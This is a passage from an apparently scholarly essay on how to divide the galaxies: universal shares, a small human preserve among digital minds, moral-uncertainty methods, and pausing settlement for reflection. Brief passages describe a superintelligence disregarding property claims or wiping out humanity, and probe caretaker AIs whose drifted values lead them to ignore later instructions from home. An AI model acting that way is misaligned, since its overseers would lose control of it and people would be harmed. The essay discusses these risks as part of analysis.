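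*Carving up the future* argues for waiting longer to decide who owns what in space. Spain and Portugal divided the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return, based on a single voyage to the Caribbean, and Brazilians still speak Portuguese as a result. The essay favors agreeing now to rule out a few futures, such as rule by immortal sadistic dictators, and dividing up space later.

### Whether anyone would honour the claims

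Simon Lermen argues in *On Owning Galaxies* that property rights are unlikely to survive superintelligence. He thinks human life depends on many specific conditions, and that many goals a superintelligence could have would lead it to wipe us out. He considers extinction a much more ordinary outcome than a universe in which AIs keep respecting people's shares.

Even without extinction, investors would end up owning galaxies only if several assumptions held. The essay *Dos Capital* lists them: humans must remain the main owners of capital and invest sensibly even though AIs can easily outthink them, and everyone must respect property claims indefinitely, at any scale. Alexander had raised a similar doubt in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, where he suggested that well-aligned superintelligences might level out human inequalities.

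One reply is that AIs may follow their developers' published rules, as companies now intend. Anyone who wanted to take everything would then have to change those rules, which would require the cooperation of safety teams, shareholders and governments. These groups have a stake in the existing order and would have little time to replace it, so existing property rights might survive by default. A critic pointed out that a whole company could do what a single executive couldn't, and that a small coalition would need to buy off far fewer people than own property today.

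I don't think this dispute much changes how the future value given up for a guaranteed share compares with its benefits. If there is only a one in ten chance that future AIs and governments honour the share, the expected loss and the expected benefit to its holders both fall to a tenth. But people will compete for shares beforehand if they believe the shares will last, even if they are wrong.

### What the owners do with it

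A guaranteed share forecloses value only if it forces people to use resources badly. If a floor gives someone a galaxy and lets them do what they like with it, the best possible future is still available, because every owner might choose the best use. Strictly speaking, L is zero. The cost appears in the expected loss, which depends on what owners would actually do and on who would have had the resources otherwise:

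expected loss = s × (u − q)

As in the share-cost formula, s is the fraction of the endowment that the floor gives out, and q is how good the use of that fraction is, relative to the best use. The new term, u, is how good the use of that fraction would have been without the floor.

If every person alive gets a galaxy, the floor's share of resources, s, is 0.4. If the owners achieve 0.3 of the best achievable value from their galaxies and the alternative holders would have achieved 0.5, the floor loses 8% of the best achievable value overall. If the alternative holders would have achieved only 0.1, the floor gains 8%. MacAskill expects the future to reach less than a tenth of its potential value, so on his view the owners would not have to do very well to beat the alternative.

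One reader of AI 2040 objected to handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replied that few groups would stay dogmatic in the same way for more than a few hundred or a few thousand years, and that agreeing to tolerate each other had worked better than religious war. The first reader's worry is stronger if people can ask AI assistants to keep them faithful to their beliefs, because those beliefs would then change much less over time.

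Selfishness might be a bigger problem than dogma, and wide ownership could help with it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses moral public goods, which are things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as civilizations full of happy people. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy and can use it either to run simulations of themselves or to create something that everyone values. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good, and barely values other people's simulations.

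Suppose a million people each have one galaxy and value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as some shared good. If they act separately, they will all run simulations of themselves. If they all agree to create the shared good instead, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards. In general, when value is linear and each person values their private good N times as much as the shared good, such a deal is worthwhile if more than N people take part.

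Forethought also works through an economy with $100 trillion and 10 billion people. People want basic goods first, with diminishing returns, and beyond that they value their simulations 5 billion times as much as the shared good. A dictator who owns everything spends $400 on basic goods and the rest on simulations. If people own equal shares but don't cooperate, together they spend $4 trillion on basic goods and $96 trillion on simulations. If they cooperate, they spend $1 trillion on basic goods and $99 trillion on the shared good.

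In this model, the deal would be worthwhile with 8 billion owners but not with a few thousand. A guaranteed galaxy for everyone could therefore raise q from nearly zero to nearly one. A guaranteed star for everyone would do little good in this way, because the gain applies only to the resources the owners control, at most 8 parts in a trillion of the total.

The result depends heavily on what people want. Forethought is very unsure about this, and describes several cases in which wide ownership doesn't help. If people always spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods, it makes no difference who owns what. If private wants can be completely satisfied, a dictator needs to satisfy only one person before spending the rest on shared goods, while a wide distribution may have to satisfy everyone first. That would take almost no extra resources if a star is enough for each person, but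 40% of the endowment if each person needs a galaxy.

Wide ownership can even make things worse if people don't cooperate. When private spending has diminishing returns, each small owner has more urgent private uses for their resources than a dictator would, so less goes to shared goods.

Owners would find it hard to cooperate on shared goods because each would prefer the others to pay. They could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, but one stubborn or irrational person could then block it. If the contract needs only 90% to sign, each person has a reason to leave it to the others. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about a shared good so that nobody would ask them to pay for it. Forethought concludes that the most promising arrangement is wide ownership with a government that can tax the owners and spend the money on goods they vote for.

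One possible way around this is evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains many agents who reason as we do, someone's decision to fund a shared good is evidence that the others will fund it too, including those too far away to contact. A dictator who accepted this reasoning might fund shared goods, so wide ownership might not be needed. Forethought's writers disagree about how large the effect would be.

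People might also agree to fund things that aren't very good, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively or leaving huge regions of space empty as nature reserves. And they might prefer to cooperate in smaller groups. Someone who values their nation's good a hundred times as much as everyone's good would rather join a billion compatriots than all 10 billion people.

This complicates the case for shares that people can't transfer. A ban that also stopped owners from pledging their galaxies to a common project, or governments from taxing them, would block the cooperation that makes wide ownership valuable. It would be better for the floor to forbid sales but allow taxes on what the galaxies produce. In the 6 billion galaxies from which no signal could ever reach home, someone would have to collect those taxes locally, which is one of the jobs that Forethought suggests for the AI guardians it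 would put on every probe.

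## A small human share in a universe of digital minds

Dividing the galaxies among everyone alive today assumes that only people have a claim to them. That may stop being true if computers can run conscious minds, because such minds might get far more wellbeing out of a galaxy than humans. On a view that adds up everyone's wellbeing, giving humans everything would then waste nearly all of the future's potential, while giving digital minds everything could end humanity. Two proposals try to avoid both outcomes by guaranteeing humans a small part of the universe and leaving the rest to digital minds.

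### The Milky Way as a preserve

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the first proposal in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, while considering an AI that works out what is objectively right and then does it. Suppose the AI concludes that the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. It would then try to turn everything within reach into hedonium, which Bostrom defined in *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, as matter organised in the best possible way for generating pleasure. Human brains aren't the most efficient way to generate pleasure, so everyone alive would probably die.

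Bostrom preferred a compromise in which the AI converts everything except a small preserve, such as the Milky Way. By his count, a hundred billion galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure, while humans and other animals could thrive in ours for billions of years. On Ord's lower count of 20 billion galaxies, the preserve would take about a billionth of the starlight within reach. If value is linear and the preserve produces nothing of value, L is also about a billionth, the same as the loss from leaving the Earth five years late.

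The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this fraction is irrelevant. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), he imagines Bostrom choosing between the two worlds as he finishes programming the AI. The other galaxies become hedonium either way, so the choice affects only the Milky Way. Choosing the preserve might mean that 10²⁴ beings thrive there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, which on the AI's theory would be by far the most immoral act anyone had ever committed. Calling the loss small because of all the other galaxies would be like excusing a murder because more than 7 billion people are still alive. Häggström admits that he would prefer the preserve too, but he denies that someone who chose it could claim to be giving morality great weight.

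He is right that a small fraction doesn't excuse a loss that brings no benefit. But the fraction matters if the preserve brings some benefit. Suppose people who expected to die would resist, and their resistance had a one in a million chance of ruining the whole outcome. On a linear view, sparing the Milky Way to remove that risk would save a thousand times as much expected value as it gave up.

### The 99.99 percent split

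Carl Shulman and Bostrom later proposed a larger human share. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term super-beneficiary for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving wellbeing from resources. They list nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, and some of these work on almost any theory of what wellbeing is:

- Software is easy to copy, so the number of digital minds could grow very quickly until hardware or energy ran out.
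- A digital mind doesn't need food, housing or medicine, so a good life could cost much less than a human one.
- Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.
- Designers could give a digital mind wishes that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as the wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

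They also think digital minds could feel pleasures that human brains can't produce. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal or mating matters nearly as much per second. Natural selection therefore favored intense pains more strongly than intense pleasures. Engineers designing digital minds could try to make the best pleasures as strong as the worst pains.

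A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the first of these routes, easy copying, differs in kind from the rest because it produces many minds that together outweigh humanity, not single minds that each outweigh a human. On a total view, this makes no difference to how people should divide resources. It would matter to someone who thinks each individual has an equal claim, because a trillion ordinary digital minds would have a trillion claims and one ecstatic mind would have only one.

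Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- Policy A gives all resources to humans.
- Policy B gives all resources to super-beneficiaries.
- Policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

On a total utilitarian view, C is about 99.99% as good as B. "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" suggests that C may also be more than 90% as good as A from an ordinary human perspective, because humans would be astronomically rich either way. The paper gives no formula for the human score, but a logarithmic one, on which every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value, roughly reproduces it. If total resources grow 10⁴⁰-fold, A gives humans 40 tenfold increases over today. C gives them one ten-thousandth of those resources, which is still 36 tenfold increases, or 90% as much value.

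Ord's figures suggest somewhat less growth. The reachable stars give off about 3 × 10³³ times as much power as humanity uses now. That is about 33.5 tenfold increases, which gives a score of 88%. The table shows other shares.

| Human share | Score on a linear view | Score on a logarithmic human view, 10⁴⁰-fold growth | Score on a logarithmic human view, 3 × 10³³-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99% | 99% |
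| 1% | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 90% | 88% |
| One billionth (the Milky Way) | 99.9999999% | 78% | 73% |

These human scores are probably too low, because the formula gives life at today's level of resources a value of zero. If life today is worth as much as ten further tenfold increases in resources, the 88% becomes 91%. With the bounded formula that reaches half its maximum at one galaxy, C scores within a millionth of A, because 0.01% of the endowment is about 2 million galaxies, or between 12 million and 1.2 billion stars for each person alive.

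The split works well only because the two views value additional galaxies differently. The utilitarian view counts every galaxy equally, while the human-centered view assigns most of the value to the first few. Someone who wanted as many biological humans as possible would also count every galaxy equally, and would rate C only 0.01% as good as A. When both views are linear, whatever one side gains the other loses, so no split scores well for both.

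### Keeping the share once digital minds exist

Shulman and Bostrom think it will be easier to describe such a future than to stop one side from trampling the other later. Humans would soon be a small minority, and principles that most people accept today would work against them. Digital minds would win every election. If every mind got the same basic income, the payments would have to shrink towards what a digital mind needs, which is too little for a human. If governments instead tried to benefit everyone equally, digital minds would get most of the money. In one example, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, so it supports 120 times as much life.

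If each mind used as much power as a human body, the human share in policy C could run about 4 × 10⁴⁰ minds. Eight billion people would own that entire share, perhaps while digital minds that needed far less power were being deleted for lack of energy.

 

Shulman and Bostrom reply that we would change the rules for humans too in similar circumstances. If anyone could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, societies would limit births or make parents post a bond. If people could clone themselves at will, a constitution might make them share one vote with their clones. Similar limits on digital minds therefore wouldn't discriminate against them for being digital. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

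To make the arrangement last, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it and would design their successors to want the same. People might object to engineering someone's consent in advance, as they would object to parents editing their children's genes for obedience. Shulman and Bostrom answer that whoever builds a digital mind has to give it some preferences, and that a well-designed mind needn't have suppressed desires that conflict with them. This is a reasonable defence of the first generation's design, but a permanent floor requires every later generation to copy the preference faithfully.

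The case for the share is also stronger before digital minds exist. On a person-affecting view, we have duties to people who exist but no duty to create new ones, so nobody is wronged if we never create super-beneficiaries. Once they exist, they have interests like anyone else, and this argument for favouring humans no longer applies.

### Choosing without knowing which view is right

Most people aren't certain of either the utilitarian or the human-centred view. Someone might be 80% confident in the logarithmic human view, on which A scores 1, C scores 0.9 and B scores 0 because humanity dies out. They might give the other 20% to the linear view, on which B scores 1, C scores 0.9999 and A scores roughly 0, assuming super-beneficiaries use resources far more efficiently than humans do.

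The most popular method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. You multiply each option's value under each theory by your confidence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. This requires a common unit of value. Suppose both views agree on the value of 8 billion people living splendidly, and call that one unit. Suppose also that one star's resources are worth at least one unit when super-beneficiaries use them. This is a cautious assumption, because the Sun's output could power 4 × 10²⁴ human bodies.

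There are at least 10²¹ stars within reach, so the human share in policy C takes at least 10¹⁷ of them. At 20% confidence in the linear view, the expected loss from choosing C over B is 2 × 10¹⁶ units, and the expected gain is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72 units. Under this method, B is therefore the better choice, and remains so unless confidence in the linear view falls below about 1 in 10¹⁷.

This result depends on the common unit. If the human-centred view's unit were worth 10¹⁷ of the linear view's units, the method would choose C. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) note that many philosophers doubt that different moral theories share any such scale. Some theories only sort acts into permitted and forbidden, while others only rank outcomes from better to worse.

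One alternative is to normalise the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same size on each. With the scores above, A gets 0.8, B gets 0.2 and C gets about 0.92. C ranks first for anyone whose confidence in the linear view is between about 9% and 99.99%. Normalising by variance instead, as in the variance voting that *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses, barely changes this.

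However, normalised scores depend on which options are on the list. Adding a fourth policy that fills the universe with suffering as bad as B is good would double the linear view's range and so halve the normalised differences between A, B and C on that view. Someone with 12% confidence in the linear view would then switch from C to A because of an option nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, suggest measuring the range only across options that no other option beats on every theory, which would exclude the fourth policy.

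Another approach is to imagine the theories negotiating. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to your confidence in it. They favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 20% of the votes has a 20% chance of winning. Without a deal, the parliament in our example would have an 80% chance of choosing A and a 20% chance of choosing B, so the human delegates would expect a score of 0.8 and the linear delegates 0.2. Both groups would score higher with C, so they have a reason to agree on it whenever confidence in the linear view is between 10% and 99.99%.

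Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula from economics, which chooses the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u is an option's value on each theory, d is its value on that theory if bargaining fails, and p is your confidence in the theory. If d is the worst score on each theory, A and B both come out at 0 and C at about 0.92. C again wins at any confidence in the linear view between 10% and 99.99%. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a billion doesn't change the winner, so a theory can't dominate just because its stakes are enormous.

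The formula has odd results elsewhere. If C weren't available, it would recommend a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B, and so a 20% chance that humanity dies out. The result also depends on how the decision is divided up. Someone who decided the fate of each galaxy separately would hold such a lottery for each one, leaving humans with about 16 billion galaxies, whereas someone who decided about all of them at once could give humans far fewer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. It was one reason they tentatively preferred normalised expected choiceworthiness in 2019, though in the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call the question open.

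Kaczmarek and colleagues instead start the negotiation by giving each theory a share of your resources in proportion to your confidence in it. The theories then trade only if both gain. Applied to the universe, this would give humans 80% by default. The human side might still trade away most of its share for security. Suppose claiming 80% risked provoking digital minds into taking everything, while claiming 0.01% didn't. On the logarithmic view with 10⁴⁰-fold growth, the human side should accept the smaller share if that risk were more than about 10%.

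The methods differ most if people can choose any share, not only one of the three policies. For our person with 80% confidence in the human view, they give these results:

| Method | Human share | L on the linear view, if the share adds no value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, common unit | at most 4% of one star | about 4 parts in 10²³ |
| Expected choiceworthiness, normalised | 4% of the universe | 4% |
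| Nash bargaining, all galaxies at once | 4% of the universe | 4% |
| Ownership in proportion to confidence, no trade | 80% of the universe | 80% |

The normalised method would choose 0.01% only for someone about 99% confident in the linear view. Shulman and Bostrom's split therefore gives humans a small share by the standards of anyone who takes the human view seriously, unless humans need to keep their claim modest to avoid conflict.

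### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The first method's result resembles a better-known problem called fanaticism. Kaczmarek and colleagues take their definition from the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism. A fanatical person prefers a chance of a large enough gain to a modest gain for certain, however small the chance.

There is a strong argument for this. A 99.9% chance of ten times as much wellbeing seems better than a very good outcome for certain. It seems better again to multiply the wellbeing by another ten and the chance by another 0.999. After 50,000 such steps, the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10²², though each step looked like an improvement. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas treat this as a paradox, because refusing to continue also seems wrong. Beyond some point, a person who refuses won't accept even a slightly lower chance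 of success for an arbitrarily large increase in the prize.

None of this applies directly to the human share. Someone who reserves 0.01% of the universe knows what they are giving up, and no long shot is involved. In our example, the problem is that a theory held with 20% confidence determines the decision over one held with 80%, because far more is at stake according to the first. Ignoring every probability below one in a trillion would change nothing, since 20% is far above that. It would only help someone whose confidence in the linear view was below one in a trillion, and who therefore faced both problems.

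People don't always object when the theory with higher stakes determines the choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who is 60% sure that eating meat is fine, 40% sure that it is as bad as cannibalism, and only slightly prefers the taste of meat. Avoiding meat seems sensible. They contrast this with someone who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but devotes her life to helping them because about 10¹⁹ exist. The human share lies between these cases. The linear view may deserve as much confidence as the worry about meat, but following it completely would take everything from the people on the other side.

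### If variety matters

Choosing between B and C assumes that hedonium would be the best use of the universe. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill argues that a universe filled with copies of the single best life would be far from ideal. He compares a world of many excellent and very different lives with a world containing the same number of copies of the best one. Most theories have to prefer the copies, because raising everyone in the varied world to the level of the best-off would improve it and give it the same amount and distribution of wellbeing as the world of copies. MacAskill prefers the varied world, and concludes that variety is valuable in itself.

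He pictures all possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel lit by lamps. Each good experience brightens its own point and the area around it, but each additional similar experience adds less light, and a point's brightness has an upper limit. The value of a world is the total brightness of the wheel, minus the brightness of a matching wheel for bad experiences. In his simplified version, the wheel has nine cells, and a cell that receives x units of wellbeing has brightness x / (x + 1). Copies of one experience can light at most six cells, so they can never be worth more than 6, while a varied world can approach 9. In the full theory, a single kind of experience lights only a tiny part of the wheel, so a universe of identical hedonium would be far less valuable than the best possible universe.

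MacAskill doesn't discuss reserving a share of resources, but his simplified formula gives its cost. Suppose the best future without the floor would put x units of wellbeing into every cell, and a floor removes a fraction s of the resources without producing anything of value. Then

L = s / (1 + (1 − s)x)

For the 0.01% share, L is almost 0.01% if x is tiny, 0.005% if x is 1, and about 0.0001% if x is 100. The cost therefore depends on whether humanity's descendants could come close to filling the wheel.

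MacAskill's illustrations suggest that they might. He mentions trillions of trillions of different forms of experience, and a case where one form needs trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to reach half its maximum brightness. Together these imply around 10⁶⁰ experiences. If the reachable stars kept up their present power output for ten billion years, they could power about 10⁶² experiences that each lasted a second and used 100 watts. x is then about 100 and L about one in a million. But the numbers are only illustrations, and if the true requirement were a thousand times higher, L would be about 0.009%, nearly the same as on a linear view.

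He also suggests a curve that stays almost straight until a cell is nearly at full brightness. On that curve, reserving a share reduces future value by the same fraction until the wheel is nearly full, after which it reduces it by almost nothing.

A human share might also add value if humans would have experiences that nobody else would. This is a weak argument for protecting biological humans in particular, because MacAskill applies his theory to experiences, not to the beings who have them, and digital minds could have most human experiences too. It is a better argument against letting whoever controls the other 99.99% fill it with one kind of experience. People who think we value variety only as a hedge, because we don't know what is best, have the same reason to keep a human share.

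MacAskill considers the view's handling of suffering its most serious weakness. If each additional copy of the same joy adds less value, each additional copy of the same misery is also less bad, so in a universe with enough suffering, a trillion more similar victims would hardly matter. Letting suffering add up without limit would avoid this, but it would bring back fanaticism, since a tiny chance of sufficiently vast suffering could then outweigh a near-certain utopia.

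Another difficulty arises if the universe is infinite, because other civilizations may already have lit every part of the wheel as brightly as possible. Nothing humanity did would then change the total, so L would be zero divided by zero. MacAskill leans towards a version of the theory that uses infinitely small numbers, so that one more good life still makes a full wheel very slightly better.

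## Waiting before settling other stars

Whether people should fill the universe with hedonium, aim for variety or keep part of it for humans depends on moral questions that may take a very long time to answer. A floor could therefore guarantee people time to answer them instead of resources. Nobody would send settlers beyond the solar system until a fixed period had passed. Some philosophers call such a period a long reflection.

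The foreclosed value, L, equals all the value lost by delaying, because in the best feasible future people leave at once and happen to get every choice right. Few people would expect that to happen. If settlers who leave at once are likely to make serious mistakes, a pause can raise the expected value even though it lowers the best case.

### Lives per second and galaxies per year

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives the best-known estimate of the loss from delay. It considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes ours, and assumes it contains 10¹³ stars. Computers powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could run 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ per second, which Bostrom rounds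 to 10²⁹. If only biological people are possible, and each star can support 10 billion of them, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives per second.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed, because extinction would prevent all of these lives, while delay would prevent only the first few. Over a billion years, the supercluster could hold 10⁴⁵ simulated lives. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point gains 1% of them in expectation, or 10⁴³, which equals the number lost in 100,000 centuries of delay. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom says "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years, longer than the one billion assumed here. The number of lives per second cancels out, so someone who thinks simulated people are impossible gets the same answer.

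The phrase in his title now usually refers to the cost of failing to expand, not the cost of expanding late, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*.

Ord measures the loss from delay by the galaxies that become unreachable. The reachable sphere loses 1 part in 5 billion of its volume each year because its radius shrinks by about one light-year in 16.5 billion, and its volume shrinks three times as fast in proportion. Thousands of stars move out of reach every second, but the loss takes 50 million years to reach 1%. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the edge of the sphere at the same distance as Ord does, where expansion has stretched a galaxy's light to about 2.8 times its original wavelength.

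The table compares the two methods for three lengths of pause. It uses 20 billion reachable galaxies for Ord's method, and simulated lives and a billion-year future for Bostrom's.

| Length of pause | Galaxies lost (Ord) | Share of all reachable galaxies | Lives forgone in the Virgo Supercluster (Bostrom) | Share of all possible lives there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | about 360 | 2 parts in 100 million | 10³⁸ | 1 part in 10 million |
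| 10,000 years | about 36,000 | 2 parts in a million | 10⁴⁰ | 1 part in 100,000 |
| 1 million years | about 3.6 million | 0.02% | 10⁴² | 0.1% |

The two estimates differ because they measure different losses. Bostrom counts the years in which a fixed region stands empty, and he treats every year as equally valuable. Ord counts the galaxies that move out of reach while people wait, and he assumes that the others lose nothing important. No galaxy in the Virgo Supercluster would move out of reach during a million-year pause, so the loss there would be zero by Ord's method. Neither loss includes the other, so the total loss is roughly their sum.

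Bostrom's share also depends on how long the supercluster stays useful. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years. If people could use the supercluster equally well for a trillion years, a million-year pause would reduce the number of lives it could support by one part in a million, and Ord's loss would be almost 200 times larger than that.

Both estimated losses are small compared with what people might gain by waiting. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or what people achieve in each galaxy, by 1 part in 5 billion. An increase in the ships' speed only a third as large would also be enough, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of their speed. If MacAskill is right that we should expect the future to achieve less than a tenth of its potential, a million years of reflection would only have to raise that share from 10%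 to 10.002% to make up for the loss Ord estimates, or to 10.01% for Bostrom's estimate.

### Using energy later

Bostrom begins his paper with an image of suns heating empty rooms. How much this wasted starlight matters depends on what a civilization can use as fuel. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime. If people can use only starlight, a million-year pause wastes about one ten-thousandth of the light of a star that shines for ten billion years. If they can instead exploit black holes, they can get over 80 times as much energy from the same star, and the pause wastes only about one millionth of that energy.

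Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilization might even gain by leaving its energy unused for a long time. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a physical constant. Computers can avoid most erasures by running calculations in a reversible way, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors. Radiation left over from the early universe keeps empty space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. As space expands, it cools, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. On these figures, the mass of the Earth would power about a hundred times as much computing in that era as the whole observable universe would today.

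The aestivation hypothesis, named after animals that sleep through hot summers, is that we may see no aliens because older civilizations are sleeping until the universe is colder and each joule does more computing. The full gain from waiting is probably out of reach, because quantum effects start to limit the hardware at around 10⁻⁸ kelvin. Space will be that cold in about 270 billion years, and each joule would still do hundreds of millions of times as much computing as it does now.

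If the hypothesis is right, Bostrom's loss per second almost disappears, because the best time to run those lives is very far in the future. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply that Sandberg and colleagues wrongly assume a computer has to dump its disorder into the background radiation. Anything that hasn't settled into equilibrium can absorb disorder too. For example, an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power the erasure of bits until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits depends on how far the bodies are from equilibrium, not on how cold the background is, and today's universe is full of matter that is far from equilibrium. They conclude that until a civilization controls all the matter it can get and has used up all the order in it, it gains nothing by waiting.

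The dispute matters less for a pause than one might expect, because both sides think a civilization should take control of matter early. In Sandberg and colleagues' account, a civilization expands first and sleeps afterwards, so aestivation is, if anything, a reason to delay using the galaxies rather than reaching them. Bennett and colleagues treat the cooling of space as another reason to claim as much as possible, since a civilization can wall off some of the background radiation and exploit the temperature difference later.

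### Sending the ships first

People could instead launch now and program the ships to secure each galaxy, then leave it alone until a message arrived from home. Ships that averaged 90% of the speed of light could reach galaxies up to about 14.9 billion light-years away. A radio message travels faster than the ships, so it could still reach all of those galaxies if people sent it at any time in the next 1.6 billion years. People could therefore reflect for that long without losing any galaxies to the delay.

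However, the holding instructions would have to be written before the reflection took place, and they would have to last for billions of years. Sandberg and colleagues think that decisions made before launch could stick even after colonies lose contact, but that people who can't renegotiate their plans later may want to leave room for several theories of value from the start. Ord warns that a civilization's values could drift over such periods into something very different. Caretakers whose values were slightly wrong might ignore the message when it arrived, and nobody could force them to obey it because they would already hold the galaxies. A short pause to get the caretakers right might therefore be worthwhile. A century of work on them would mean losing about 360 galaxies.

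### Rivals

Ord's figures assume that nobody else takes the galaxies while we wait. Bostrom limited his estimate to the Virgo Supercluster partly because he was less sure that larger regions would still be empty when we arrived.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, try to work out whether we have rivals from when humans appeared. Evolution probably had to complete several very unlikely steps to produce a species like ours. The chance of completing n such steps grows with the nth power of the time available, so planets around long-lived stars should have a much better chance than the Earth did. On most assumptions, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, which makes us strangely early.

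Hanson and colleagues' explanation is that some civilizations, which they call "grabby", expand quickly and leave no room for newcomers to evolve. If so, any species that sees an empty sky must have arrived before the space ran out. They estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, and the rate at which grabby civilizations appear from the date of our own arrival. They infer that these civilizations expand at close to light speed, since otherwise we would expect to see large alien territories in the sky. They conclude that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

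In this model, each civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so humanity's share would be at most 0.15% of Ord's 20 billion. A pause would take a larger fraction of it. Suppose a rival's frontier is approaching as fast as ours would expand, and the two would meet T years after we set out. If we wait d years first, the rival gains d years of travel and the meeting point moves towards us by half that distance. Ignoring the expansion of space, the volume we end up with shrinks by a fraction of about

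3d / 2T

A million-year pause would lose us about 0.08% of our galaxies if T is 2 billion years, and 0.75% if T is 200 million years. That is 4 to 40 times the share we would lose in an empty universe.

If there are rivals, a pause loses fewer galaxies in absolute terms. Even 0.75% of 30 million galaxies is only 225,000, compared with 3.6 million if there are no rivals. Someone who holds the linear view and is unsure whether rivals exist can therefore almost ignore them when estimating the loss from a pause, because nearly all the galaxies at stake are in the case without rivals. The loss to rivals is smaller still if one cares about how the galaxies are used regardless of who uses them, since the rivals might use them well.

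It is hard to say how likely rivals are. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that, given how little scientists know about the origin of life and intelligence, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the observable universe. The lack of visible signs of other civilizations is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because machines could spread between the stars without producing the galaxy-sized signs that astronomers look for, according to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026). Ord describes how a civilization could also hide on purpose, by delaying any visible activity in a galaxy until light from that activity could no longer get beyond the region the civilization meant to settle.

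### Dangers of staying at home

A pause keeps everyone in one solar system, where a single disaster could kill them all. Ord compares a civilization spread over many worlds to a species, which can outlive any one of its members. If each year carried a one in a million chance of a catastrophe that humanity would survive only if it had already spread out, the risk over a century would be 0.01%, more than 5,000 times the share of galaxies lost in that time. The risk would be 1% over 10,000 years and 63% over a million years. Reflection has to remove more risk than the waiting adds, so a very long pause makes sense only if people have first made their home extremely safe, or if they are allowed to settle a few nearby stars in the meantime.

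The pause might also never end. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists ways a pause in AI development could go wrong, and several apply to a pause in settlement too. Some parties might cheat. Governments might build a powerful system of control to stop them, and push the world towards totalitarianism. A brief moratorium might become a permanent ban without anyone declaring one.

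The expected loss from a pause is about p + c, where p is the chance that the pause becomes permanent and c is the share of value lost through delay. For a million-year pause, c is 0.02% by Ord's method, so a 1 in 5,000 chance of a permanent ban doubles the expected loss. For a century-long pause, a 1 in 50 million chance is enough to double it. The length of the pause therefore matters much less than how reliably it ends.

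A small chance that the pause becomes permanent can also cancel its benefits. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival without a pause and an 81% chance with one. If there is a 1% chance that the pause never ends, the chance of surviving and expanding is 0.81 × 0.99, or 80.2%, which is slightly better than not pausing. With a 2% chance of a permanent pause, the figure falls to 79.4%, and leaving at once is better.

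Much depends on what happens to the ban if there is no new agreement. If it lapses on a set date, those who want to continue it have to persuade others again. If settlement instead needs the approval of every major power, any one of them can block it forever. But nobody can promise that a lapse date will remain in force for a million years, which is about 200 times as long as recorded history.

### The price for people alive today

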